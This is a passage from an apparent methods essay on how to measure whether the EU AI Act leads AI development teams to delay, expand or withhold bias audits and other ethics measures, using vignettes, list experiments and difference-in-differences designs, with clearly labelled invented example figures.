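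High ratings can also mislead. *Overclaiming. An international investigation using PISA data* (Jerrim, Parker and Shure, 2023) uses a 2012 survey in which 15-year-olds rated their familiarity with 16 mathematical terms, three of which ("proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction") don't exist. Among about 40,000 teenagers in English-speaking countries, Americans and Canadians claimed the most knowledge of the invented terms. Teenagers in Ireland, Northern Ireland and Scotland claimed the least, with the Scots about 0.4 standard deviations below the North Americans.

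If adult engineers behave similarly, North Americans could report more familiarity with ethics principles without knowing them any better. Teenagers' claims about mathematics are only indirect evidence of how engineers behave. Overclaiming also seems unlikely to explain why women rated their familiarity with the principles higher, because boys overclaimed more than girls in the PISA data. A survey could easily check for overclaiming by adding an invented item to the list, such as "the Ostend Protocol on AI Fairness", and seeing who claims to know it.

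### Asking about one product

To measure caution, a survey should ask what happened to particular pieces of work. It could begin: "Think of the AI product you spent the most time working on in the past 12 months, even if your company has since cancelled it." The respondent then names the product and says what it does and where people use it, which helps establish whether the AI Act covers it.

The survey should also describe each ethics measure by what people do, because the names are ambiguous. When Baldwin and colleagues asked developers whether their company carried out ethics-related risk and impact assessments, 64.5% of the 107 who answered said yes. But one described routine security and compliance checks, and another wrote only "Peer reviews". These definitions would leave less room for confusion:

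- Bias audit: comparing the system's results or errors for at least two groups of people, such as men and women.
- Impact assessment: writing down, before release, whom the system could harm and how.
- Model documentation: writing down what the model is for, what data it learned from and where it is known to fail.

Four questions could then separate delay, care and withholding:

1. For each measure, has your team finished it, started it, planned it for later, postponed it, dropped it or never planned it? When did you first plan to finish it, and when did you finish it or do you now expect to? When did the product go on sale?
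2. For the last bias audit you finished, which groups did you compare, how many working days did it take, and who outside the team reviewed it? How did this differ from your plan, and what did you change in the product afterwards?
3. Since January 2024, has your company cancelled this product, held it back or switched off a feature in any country, or removed a public statement about its fairness or safety? What, where and when?
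4. What was the main reason for each measure you finished, expanded, postponed or dropped, and for anything you held back?

Suppose the Lyon software house planned to audit its hiring program in March and start selling it in April. Its answers could follow any of these patterns:

| Answers | Kind of caution |
|---|---|
| The audit moved to September, but sales began in April | Delay |
| The audit took until May because the team added age and an outside reviewer, and sales began in June | Care, which also made the product late |
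| The team finished the audit in March, but the company switched off automatic ranking for EU customers | Withholding |

A late audit does less harm if the team delays the product's release until the audit is done. A simple way to gauge delay is therefore to ask what share of its planned measures a team hadn't finished when the product went on sale.

That share can mislead on its own, because a team that plans nothing can't postpone anything. In an invented survey, 100 European and 100 North American products could each have had all three measures, which makes 300 per region:

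| | Planned | Finished by release | Share of planned measures unfinished | Share of all 300 finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 240 | 180 | 25% | 60% |
| North America | 150 | 135 | 10% | 45% |

The Europeans postponed or dropped more of what they planned, but they also completed more ethics measures. A survey should report both shares.

Respondents should first answer the question about reasons in their own words. They can then choose from a randomly ordered list that includes lack of time or staff, missing data, cost, a change in the product, a customer's request, waiting for official guidance, and a legal requirement. Anyone who picks a legal reason should name the law, since it might be the GDPR rather than the AI Act. The invitation shouldn't mention the AI Act, or respondents may think of it more readily.

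The survey should ask why teams finished measures as well as why they postponed them. Otherwise, it would record the law's influence only when it delayed them. Asking about both would cover the tester who cited EU laws and another who told Baldwin and colleagues that their company lacked "the resources and processes" for assessments.

People forget dates, so respondents should be able to pause the survey and check their project records.

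### When the same number means different things

Some parts of caution, such as how thorough an audit was, are hard to measure without ratings. Heine, Lehman and colleagues argue in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* that people rate themselves against those around them, which they call the reference-group effect. A 175 cm man may call himself tall where the average is 173 cm, while a 180 cm man may call himself short where the average is 183 cm.

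The same effect could hide a benefit of the Act. Suppose the Act led European companies to train all their engineers in fairness. Each engineer would know more, but so would the colleagues they compare themselves with, so they might all still tick "somewhat familiar".

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* examined how people in different countries rate their own social and economic status. People in richer countries rated themselves higher, which suggests that they weren't comparing themselves only with their compatriots. This finding may not carry over to ethics principles, because most people have some idea of how rich their country is, but an engineer in Turin probably has little idea how well engineers in Denver understand fairness.

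People in different countries can also set different thresholds for the same answer. *Vignettes and Self-reports of Work Disability in the US and The Netherlands* (Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest, 2007) reports that among people aged 45 to 54, 36.8% of the Dutch and 17.6% of Americans said a health problem limited the work they could do. Yet most of the illnesses compared were more common among the Americans.

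The researchers asked people in the United States and the Netherlands to rate the same imaginary workers. One had occasional back pain, but none for several months. About 38% of Americans and 25% of the Dutch said this person was "not at all" limited. The Dutch were also more likely to choose the middle of the scale.

The researchers estimated how Dutch people aged 51 to 64 would have described themselves by American standards. The share reporting a work disability fell from 35.8% to 28.3%, compared with about 23% in the US, so different standards explained more than half the gap. But standards explained almost the whole gap when the researchers used only the descriptions of emotional problems, and less than a quarter when they used only those of heart disease. A correction that works for ratings of privacy might therefore be wrong for ratings of fairness.

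### Anchoring vignettes

Descriptions like these are called anchoring vignettes. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) set out the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Respondents rate themselves, then rate several imaginary people on the same scale. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so if two groups consistently rate them differently, the groups are probably using different standards.

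A vignette about fairness might read: "Robin knows that a hiring program can disadvantage women and has read a short guide to testing for this, but has never run a test." Two engineers then rate their own familiarity with fairness, and Robin's, from 1 to 5:

| | Own rating | Rating of Robin | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| European engineer | 3 | 2 | Above Robin |
| American engineer | 4 | 4 | Level with Robin |

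The European rates her familiarity with fairness lower than the American rates his. But she ranks higher relative to Robin, because she considers herself more familiar with fairness than Robin is, while the American considers himself only as familiar as Robin.

With a single vignette, a respondent can only be below, level with or above the person described. Three vignettes with increasing levels of knowledge give seven positions: below all three, above all three, level with one of them, or in one of the two gaps between them. J vignettes give 2J + 1 positions if respondents put the vignettes in the same order and don't give two of them the same rating.

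King and colleagues tried the method on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, asking how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party and nothing similar had happened in China. Adjusting for how respondents rated the vignettes reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below an imaginary man who couldn't vote and "suffers in silence".

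One of the vignette method's two assumptions is response consistency, which means that people judge themselves and the imaginary people by the same standard. A modest engineer who judges her own knowledge more strictly than an imaginary person's would violate this assumption, so vignettes don't correct for that kind of modesty.

Vignette equivalence is the assumption that everyone understands the description in the same way. It would fail if "run a test" suggested a formal audit to a German and a ten-minute script to an American. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* tested this assumption and response consistency on widely used health vignettes, with data that included more than 52,000 people in ten countries. It found encouraging results for response consistency but substantial violations of vignette equivalence between countries.

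Researchers should therefore try out their vignettes in each country first. Baldwin and colleagues tested their survey questions on members of their own lab, which probably wouldn't reveal how engineers in Poland or Spain understand them.

Adjusting self-ratings with vignettes doesn't always change the results. *Comparability of self-reported conscientiousness across 21 countries* (2012) used 30 vignettes and found that people in different countries had similar standards, so the adjustment barely altered the ranking of countries. Self-ratings can still be wrong for reasons that vignettes don't correct. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* found that national averages of self-rated conscientiousness didn't match behaviour and other indicators that should go with it.

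### Do the questions work the same way in both regions?

Researchers often combine several ratings into one score, for example for how much care a team takes. To compare the scores between regions, they need measurement invariance, which means that equally careful teams give the same answers on average wherever they are. A simple model of one answer is:

answer = a + b × care + error

Here, a is the question's starting level and b is how much the answer rises with each extra point of care. Suppose the question is how thoroughly a team documents its models. In both regions b is 0.5, but a is 1.5 in Europe, where customers demand more paperwork, and 1.0 in North America. A team with a true care level of 4 would then answer 3.5 in Europe and 3.0 in North America, so the European team would look more careful only because of its customers.

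To check for this, researchers fit the model to data from both regions and see whether the fit gets much worse when a and b must be the same in both. If only b is the same, they can still study relationships, such as whether larger companies take more care. To compare the regions' averages, they also need a to be the same. If one question fails the check, they can drop it or let its a differ between regions, as long as enough other questions work the same way in both.

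This check can miss a difference that affects every question. If Europeans rated themselves half a point lower on every question than equally careful people elsewhere, the model would give the same result as if Europeans took less care. Vignettes might reveal the difference, which is one reason to combine the methods. Menold, Biddle and colleagues do so in *Reducing Cross-Cultural Comparability Bias Obtained with Measurement Invariance Analysis*, a study of refugees.

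### Answers that people may hide

Even a clear factual question may not get an honest answer, because people withhold the truth when they fear that others will judge or punish them (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020, *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*). A European engineer whose company has ignored a legal duty has more to fear from admitting it than an American engineer whose company never had that duty. Direct questions could therefore understate delay most where the Act applies, hiding the effect the survey is meant to measure.

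A list experiment lets people admit something without saying so directly. In a survey of companies covered by the Act, a random half of the respondents would see four harmless statements about the past year:

- We changed our cloud provider.
- We hired a developer.
- We moved offices.
- We missed a sales target.

A survey could show half the companies four statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one: "We released an AI product without a notice that the law required." Everyone would report only how many statements are true. If the average is 1.9 in the first group and 2.1 in the second, the difference of 0.2 suggests that about 20% of the companies left out a required notice.

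A list experiment works only if adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people count the others, and if they count it honestly. The harmless statements also need to mix common and rare events so that few people will answer "five", which would reveal that the sensitive statement applies to them.

The main drawback is imprecision. Suppose 1,000 people take part, 500 in each group, and their answers have a standard deviation of 1. The 95% margin of error is then:

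1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.12, or 12 percentage points

If the same 1,000 people answered a direct question honestly, the margin would be about 2.5 points. A list experiment comparing two regions, with 500 respondents in each, would have a margin of about 25 points on the difference between them. Blair and colleagues therefore treat the choice of method as a trade-off between bias and precision. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) shows that researchers can extract more information from the data than they get by subtracting one average from the other, but comparing regions would still be difficult with a small survey.

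A list experiment also can't identify which companies broke the rule, so researchers can't link the answer to a date or a reason. It is most useful as a check on the direct questions. A cheaper alternative may be forgiving wording, such as "Many teams have to release a product before they have finished every check. Did this happen to yours?"

### Finding the right teams

Even with good questions, a survey has to reach the right people. Baldwin and colleagues had to select Prolific respondents by industry because the site couldn't filter them by role. Paid survey sites also miss everyone who doesn't take paid surveys, which probably includes many senior engineers and company lawyers. Recruiting through forums over-represents people who like discussing AI online. Both methods recruit individuals rather than teams, so two respondents could unknowingly describe the same product.

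A better approach starts with a sampling frame, a list of the companies the survey is meant to represent. Business registers don't reliably show which companies work on AI, so researchers could supplement them with companies found through job advertisements for machine learning engineers, app stores, patent filings, public contracts and model-sharing platforms. They should use equivalent sources in both regions, because a European list drawn from government registers and an American one drawn from start-up databases would contain different kinds of companies.

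After removing duplicates, the researchers would group the companies by region, size and sector, and draw a random sample from each group. They would ask each sampled company for a list of its AI products and pick one at random. The list would have to include products cancelled in the past two years, because the researchers could not measure withholding without them. An engineer and a manager would then answer separately, since the engineer may know what the team tested and the manager may know why the launch date changed.

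The results also need weights. If a company has ten products and the researchers pick one, that product has to count as ten when they estimate the share of products with a bias audit. Otherwise, companies with a single product would count for too much.

Measuring caution with a survey would take more work than most research on practitioners so far. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only 28 used surveys, with an average of about 200 participants. Suppose a survey covered 100 teams in each region, and 35% of the European teams but 25% of the North American ones had postponed a bias audit. The margin of error on that ten-point difference would be about 13 points, so the survey could easily miss it. With 400 teams in each region, the margin would fall to about 6 points.

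The invitation should describe a survey about "how companies develop and release AI products", without mentioning ethics, so that it doesn't mainly attract people who are enthusiastic about ethics. Researchers could also use the sampling frame, which records each company's size and sector, to check whether the companies that refused differ in size or sector from those that took part.

### Checking answers against documents and code

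Researchers can compare some survey answers with outside evidence. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, gives the example of using public records to check whether people voted. For AI teams, the equivalent evidence is mostly inside the company.

Researchers could ask a random subset of teams for the original project plan, the dated audit report, the release notes and the code that ran the tests. A company that won't send these could show them to a researcher on site. Two people should judge the material separately, without seeing the team's survey answers and, where possible, without knowing its region.

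Suppose 60% of European teams and 70% of North American teams say they finished a bias audit. If evidence supports 90% of the European claims but only 60% of the North American ones, the confirmed share is 54% in Europe and 42% in North America, which puts Europe above North America instead of below it.

That reversal could itself be misleading, because European teams may keep better records for legal reasons. Examining the test code helps, because its version history shows when engineers wrote and changed it, and rerunning it shows whether it compares groups of people. An engineer who wrote a useful test but no report would then still get credit.

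Researchers should also check some of the teams that answered no. When Baldwin and colleagues asked requirements analysts about risk and impact assessments, one replied that "another unit is responsible". An engineer in such a company might report that no audit took place, unaware that colleagues elsewhere had already finished one.

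## Which study designs could isolate the effect of the Act?

Researchers can't tell whether the Act explains why European and North American teams differ if they question them only once, however good the questions are. They need to estimate what European teams would have done without the Act. The most promising designs compare how ethical work changes over time in teams the Act covers with how it changes in similar teams the Act doesn't cover.

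### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose researchers ask teams whether they ran a bias audit on their latest product, once before some of the Act's duties start and once after. These are invented results:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams the Act covers | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Teams it doesn't cover | 42% | 58% | +16 points |

The first row alone suggests that the Act increased audits. But audits rose even faster where the Act doesn't apply, perhaps because testing software improved. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first:

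effect = (50 − 40) − (58 − 42) = 10 − 16 = −6 points

On this estimate, 56% of the covered teams would have run an audit without the Act, but 50% did. The Act could therefore be making teams less likely to run audits even while audits become more common.

The two groups can start at different levels. A lasting difference between them, for example in schooling or in how people use rating scales, affects both surveys equally and cancels out in the subtraction. The GDPR's influence on ethical work also cancels out, as long as it was the same in both surveys.

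The estimate is correct only if audits in the covered teams would also have risen by 16 points without the Act. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) describes this parallel-trends assumption as the key to the method. Researchers can't test it directly because they can't observe the covered teams without the Act, so they usually check whether audits changed by similar amounts in both groups in earlier years.

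Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often miss real differences. With separate samples of 200 teams per group in each year, the margin of error on the difference between two changes would be about 14 percentage points. If the audit rate among European teams were already falling behind the comparison group's by three points a year, the check would probably miss it.

### When teams react before the law applies

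Difference-in-differences also assumes that the first survey takes place before the law has had any effect. That is doubtful for the Act, since companies knew about most of its duties years in advance.

Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, gives a formula for correcting the estimate:

true effect = estimate + anticipation − difference in trends

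Anticipation is how much the coming law had already changed the covered group's caution by the first survey. The difference in trends is how much faster or slower caution would have grown in the covered group than in the comparison group if there had been no law.

Suppose companies preparing for the Act had already raised the share of covered teams with an audit by four points, from 36% to 40%. The true effect would then be −6 + 4 = −2 points. If teams had instead been putting off audits until the rules were clear, lowering the share by four points, the true effect would be −6 − 4 = −10 points.

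Data from earlier years can't show which correction to use. Covered teams might have fallen three points behind the others in the years before the first survey. If they fell behind because they were waiting for the Act, the true effect is −6 − 3 = −9 points. If they fell behind because they had less funding, and would have fallen another three points behind without the Act, it is −6 + 3 = −3 points.

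Fenaroli suggests calculating how large these problems would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In the invented example, the effect stays negative unless anticipation minus the difference in trends reaches six points. One of her applications is Medicare Part D, a US drug insurance scheme that launched two years after it was announced. Her calculation pointed to negative anticipation, which matches earlier evidence that people delayed buying medicines until the insurance covered them. Teams that wait for an official audit standard would behave in much the same way.

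Researchers must also decide which effect to measure. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, separate the effect of deciding on a policy from the effect of putting it into practice. A survey in 2027 could be the baseline for measuring what happens when the high-risk duties start, but it would come too late to measure the effect of the EU's decision to regulate AI, the only effect that could explain answers from the summer of 2024.

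*Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) recommends treating a law that is announced early as starting on the date of the announcement. For the Act, that date would be April 2021 or earlier. Tomić and Dragičević found that AI patenting in the EU followed the cumulative number of EU policy documents on AI more closely than it followed the Act's proposal, which they see as a sign of anticipation. This evidence is weak because a cumulative number can only rise, and AI patents were rising for many other reasons.

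The best existing baseline may be the survey of AI start-ups by Bessen and colleagues, which ended a month before the Commission proposed the Act. Repeating its questions about ethics principles would give a rough difference-in-differences estimate, although the original sample was small.

### Exposure instead of location

The Act follows products into the EU market, so researchers can compare teams by where their products go as well as by where they work:

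| | Product sold in the EU | Product sold only elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Team in the EU | Munich team with German customers | Munich team with only American customers |
| Team outside the EU | Boston team with German customers | Boston team with only American customers |

Comparing the two Boston teams removes most influences specific to Europe, such as schooling and language. The two Munich teams allow the same comparison within Europe. If the Act affects ethical work, that work should change in both teams with German customers. If it changes in both Munich teams and neither Boston team, something else about Europe is a better explanation.

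Companies choose their markets, which weakens a comparison between exporters and other companies. A Boston company with German customers is probably larger than one without, and may already have a legal department. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of any constant difference between the two groups, but not the effect of exporters' ethics budgets growing faster for reasons unrelated to the Act.

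Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, compared companies with higher and lower exposure to the GDPR before and after 2018. They measured exposure as the share of consumer sales that went to EU consumers, calculated for each industry in each country. Their data covered 276,638 companies with patents, all outside the EU, from 2011 to 2020. Profits fell by 2.1% among exposed technology companies, while sales didn't change, which suggests that compliance costs reduced profits.

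Several of their precautions would also suit a study of the AI Act:

- They fixed exposure using sales in 2010. If researchers used current sales, a company that left the EU because of the law would count as unexposed, which would hide the withdrawal.
- They adjusted for economic changes in the EU, since a recession there would also hurt companies that export to it.
- They pretended that the law had started in other years, and found no effect in those years.
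- They looked for an effect in mining and non-digital manufacturing, where the GDPR should matter little, and found none.

Frey and Presidente don't claim to have shown cause and effect, because exposure might be correlated with something they didn't measure. They also assigned every company the average exposure of its industry and country. A survey could improve on this by asking each company about its own customers.

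Researchers would also have to work out which of the Act's duties apply to each product. Vendors of commercial compliance checkers claim their tools do this, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), but having two lawyers classify each product independently would be safer.

### When the law changes companies it doesn't cover

A comparison group is less useful if the law changes its behaviour too. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found signs of this with the GDPR. They tracked more than 110,000 websites for a year before the law applied and six months afterwards, counting how many outside companies' servers each site contacted for services such as advertising. The number dropped immediately in all four groups:

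| | EU audience | Other audience |
|---|---|---|
| Website based in the EU | −7.6% | −4.9% |
| Website based elsewhere | −4.5% | −2.2% |

The GDPR didn't apply to the last group. Using that group as the comparison gives an estimated effect of 7.6 − 2.2 = 5.4 points for EU websites with EU audiences. If the websites in that group were copying European practice, this estimate leaves out more than a quarter of the law's effect. If they were reacting to something else, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal at Facebook two months earlier, subtracting their drop is correct.

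Peukert and colleagues concluded that a valid control group was hard to find, and relied mainly on the timing of the drop. They think other causes were probably negligible. But by November 2018 the websites beyond the law's reach were contacting more outside servers than before the GDPR, so the timing of the second survey can also change the answer.

It isn't clear how common such spillovers are. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found that 75% of the firms they sampled used the same privacy policy on their American and EU websites, but Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, found that most American online services give EU consumers more protection than US consumers. Neither study concerns bias audits, which may be easier to standardise than websites because a company that sells the same model everywhere can audit it once.

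Spillover usually makes the law's effect look smaller. If the Act reduced audits by eight points in covered teams and two points in comparison teams, the estimated reduction would be six points instead of eight. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found more spillover among firms with a physical presence in the EU, so the comparison group should be companies with no EU customers or offices.

### High-risk and other products

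A shock unrelated to the Act, such as a funding slump in Europe, might lead companies that mainly sell there to cut all kinds of testing. A triple difference can remove the effect of such a shock, because the Act's main duties fall only on high-risk products, while the slump affects other products too.

Suppose the earlier figures described high-risk products such as hiring tools, and the researchers also asked about other products:

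| Change in share of teams running audits | High-risk products | Other products | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in the EU | +10 | +5 | +5 |
| Sold only elsewhere | +16 | +9 | +7 |

effect = (10 − 5) − (16 − 9) = 5 − 7 = −2 points

Audits of other products also grew four points more slowly in the EU. The triple difference subtracts those four points as a regional shock, leaving two of the original six as the estimated effect of the Act.

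Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna explain that the design suits cases where a law applies only if two conditions both hold. Here, the conditions are selling in the EU and having a high-risk product. The design allows audits to grow at different rates in the two markets and for the two kinds of product. But it assumes that, without the Act, the gap in audit growth between high-risk and other products would have been the same in both markets. New York City has required bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023, which could break this assumption by increasing the number of audits of high-risk products outside the EU.

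The triple difference can also subtract part of the Act's effect. If makers of music recommenders wrongly believe that the Act covers them strictly and so postpone audits, the calculation counts the delay as a regional shock. Other products also have some duties, although *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) describes the effort as usually manageable. Researchers should therefore publish both the simple difference of −6 and the triple difference of −2.

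Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna show that when researchers adjust for company size or sector, subtracting one difference-in-differences estimate from another can give a badly wrong result, because each estimate is adjusted to a different mix of companies. Their software adjusts every estimate to the mix in the group the law covers. When they re-analysed China's emissions trading scheme, a standard method gave a significant effect on low-carbon patents, while theirs gave a smaller, non-significant one.

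Researchers could also compare products within one company, for example a bank's credit-scoring program and its customer service chatbot. A budget cut or a new head of ethics affects both, so it wouldn't explain a difference between them. But the two products may share staff. If the Act leads the bank to move an auditor from the chatbot to the credit program, the credit program gains an audit and the chatbot loses one. The comparison would show a gain of two audits, although the bank's total hasn't changed.

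### Natural experiments within the Act

Sometimes an event changes the rules for some people and not others, almost as an experimenter would. For example, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT began abruptly on 31 March 2023 and ended four weeks later. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, compared developers in Italy with developers in France and Portugal, using the public activity of 88,022 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian developers' productivity fell by 6.4% when they lost access, and their knowledge sharing with other developers rose by 9.6% when they regained it.

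Developers had little time to prepare for the ban, and all three countries were already under the same EU laws. No comparison for the AI Act is as clean, but several are possible.

**Staggered start dates.** The high-risk duties reach hiring tools in December 2027 and surgical robots eight months later, so surgical robots could serve as a comparison for hiring tools during those eight months. However, the makers of surgical robots already follow strict safety rules and will probably be preparing for their own deadline. After August 2028, hiring tools would be a poor comparison for surgical robots. If the Act is still increasing audits of hiring tools, its effect on the robots will look too small. For this reason, Roth and colleagues call comparisons between groups that are both already under a policy "forbidden".

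A study could compare audits of high-risk products with audits of other products before and after it looked likely that the August 2026 deadline for high-risk duties would be postponed. Audits of high-risk products should have slowed relative to the others if the deadline had been pushing teams to run them, and picked up if fear of the deadline had been putting teams off. But there is no sharp date that separates the two periods, because the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 and it took effect in July 2026. The postponement also changed only what companies expected, because no high-risk duty had applied yet.

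The Omnibus also made it easier to use sensitive data for bias testing, which could have increased audits at the same time. Studying only audits for gender bias, which don't need such data, would mostly avoid this problem.

A study could use the Act's lower maximum fines for smaller companies. EU law generally counts a company as small or medium-sized only if it has fewer than 250 employees. For example, two companies might each have an annual turnover of €40 million, but one has 240 employees and the other has 260. For most breaches of the Act, the smaller company's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €1.2 million. The larger company's maximum was €15 million until the Omnibus extended the lower ceiling to companies of its size. If large fines cause caution, the larger company should have become less cautious relative to the smaller one after July 2026.

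This comparison isolates the effect of the maximum fine, since both companies have the same basic duties. But these fines are still hypothetical, so engineers may not care about the maximum or even know of it. The Omnibus also simplified the larger company's paperwork. And a survey of a few hundred companies would include very few this close to the size limit.

British teams are a better comparison than American ones in one respect, because they share the GDPR's rules but not the AI Act's. Tomić and Dragičević report that AI patents rose by 51% in the UK and 87% in the EU around the time the Act was proposed. These figures don't suggest that the Act suppressed patents, but the EU was also spending heavily on technology. Researchers would have to leave out the many British companies that sell to the EU. The UK has also changed its data protection law since 2025, including its rules on automated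 decisions.

### Changing the law in a scenario

Researchers can't randomly decide which companies the Act covers, but they can do so in an imaginary case. A scenario might read: "Your team plans to release a hiring program in three weeks. An audit for gender bias would take five." Chance would then decide which version of two further details each respondent reads:

- The law requires the audit, or no law requires it.
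- Official guidance explains how to do the audit, or such guidance doesn't exist yet.

Respondents would say what their team would most likely do: finish the audit and release late, run a shorter audit, release first and audit later, drop the audit, or drop the product. The scenario shouldn't name the AI Act, so that people in Hamburg and Denver react to the situation described rather than to what they have heard about the Act.

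Invented results could look like this:

| Would release without a finished audit | Clear guidance | No guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Law requires the audit | 15% | 35% |
| No law requires it | 40% | 42% |

Here, the legal duty reduces unaudited releases by 25 points with clear guidance and by only 7 without it. These results would suggest that the EU should publish its standards quickly, but they would count against the idea that the duty itself makes teams skip audits. If it did, the figures would be higher in the top row than in the bottom row.

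With 800 respondents, 200 per version, the margin of error on the average effect of the duty would be between six and seven points. The margin of error on how much guidance changes that effect would be twice as large, about 13 points, so the 18-point difference in this example would be only just distinguishable from chance.

Scenarios can separate the effect of a duty from the effect of vagueness, which real laws mix together. They have the same weakness as the experiment with American managers, because respondents face no consequences for what they say their team would do. They also can't show how often teams face the choices described.

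### How many people would a study need?

Baldwin and colleagues surveyed 118 Europeans and 201 North Americans. A study of this size has a good chance of finding only fairly large differences. The smallest difference it can reliably detect, in standard deviations, is:

(z for the significance threshold + z for power) × √(1/118 + 1/201)

The first z is 1.96 for the usual 5% threshold. The second is 0.84 for the usual 80% power, which means an 80% probability that the study will find a difference that really exists. The square root is √(0.00847 + 0.00498) = 0.116. The smallest detectable difference is therefore (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.116 = 0.325, about a third of a standard deviation.

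| Design | Calculation | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| One survey, 5% threshold | 2.80 × 0.116 | 0.325 |
| One survey, threshold of 0.0031 | (2.96 + 0.84) × 0.116 | 0.44 |
| Two surveys of different people | 0.325 × √2 | 0.46 |
| Two surveys of the same people | 0.325 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) | 0.25 |

The second row uses the stricter threshold that corrects for 16 tests. Even the first row understates the smallest detectable difference for the result behind the claim, because that result came only from respondents with AI development experience. If three-quarters of each regional group had such experience, it would be about 0.38 at the 5% threshold.

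The last two rows are for difference-in-differences, which measures how the regional gap changes between two surveys. Surveying different people each time makes the estimate less precise, because both gaps contain sampling error. Interviewing the same people again helps, because someone who always gives modest ratings does so both times, and the effect cancels out. The calculation assumes a correlation of 0.7 between a person's two answers. With a correlation of 0.5, the result would be 0.325, the same as for a single survey.

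Some people won't answer a second time. If 30% of each group dropped out, the smallest detectable difference would rise from 0.25 to 0.30.

Precise measurement also doesn't fix a poor comparison. With a survey of 10,000 people, researchers could measure the change in the gap between Europe and North America very precisely and still mistake the effect of a European funding slump for the effect of the Act.

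### A study that could test the claim

The best opportunity is the start of the high-risk duties in December 2027. Researchers could follow 1,600 teams, 400 in each of four groups:

- teams with high-risk products sold in the EU
- teams with the same kinds of products sold only elsewhere
- teams with other products sold in the EU
- teams with other products sold only elsewhere

The "other products" should still affect some people differently from others, as recommenders and customer service chatbots do, so that a bias audit makes sense. About half the teams selling in the EU should work outside it, to show whether any effect depends on where teams sell or where they work. Each team should be grouped by its sales and products in 2026 and stay in that group, even if its company later stops selling in the EU or drops a high-risk product.

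The researchers should survey the teams four times, in January 2027, November 2027, December 2028 and December 2029. Each time, they would ask each team about the newest product it had launched or substantially redesigned in the past year. Following one existing product wouldn't work, because the Act exempts systems already on the market. The exemption could also cause a rush of unaudited launches in late 2027, which would make the Act look more effective in the later surveys. Repeating the analysis without the November 2027 survey would show whether such a rush affects the results.

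The main outcome should be the share of these products that went on sale without a finished gender-bias audit, with cancelled products counted separately. As secondary outcomes, the thoroughness of the audits would measure care, and the number of cancelled products and withheld features would measure withholding. The researchers should check a random quarter of the answers against dated reports and code.

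Most of the precision comes from returning to the same teams. A yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. If a team's answers have a correlation of 0.5 between surveys, the smallest triple difference that the study can reliably detect is:

2.80 × 0.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.5) / 2) × √(4/400) = 0.099, or about 10 percentage points

The term inside the first square root is divided by two because there are two surveys before the duties start and two after. The 95% margin of error would be about seven points. This assumes nobody drops out, so the researchers would need to recruit more than 1,600 teams.

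Researchers should publish in advance how they will interpret the results. If the triple difference showed that unaudited releases had risen by more than seven points, this would strongly support the claim that the Act causes delay, especially if teams named the Act as their reason. If unaudited releases fell by two points or more, the study would rule out an increase of five points or more, so any delay would be small at most. A result between these limits would leave the question open. If audits became more thorough or more products stayed off the market, but unaudited releases didn't increase, the Act would be making practitioners more cautious, though not in the way claimed.

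The researchers should also compare the two groups' other products, in case the Act causes a more general caution that the triple difference would remove. This comparison would have a margin of error of about five points. If unaudited releases rose by more than that among teams selling in the EU, and by as much in Boston as in Munich, a problem specific to European companies probably wouldn't explain the rise. Teams might then be reacting to duties that don't apply to them.

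This study would start too late to show how teams reacted to the Act between 2021 and 2026. To cover those years, the researchers could ask participating companies for code histories going back to 2019 and compare when teams with and without EU customers added, changed or removed their bias tests.
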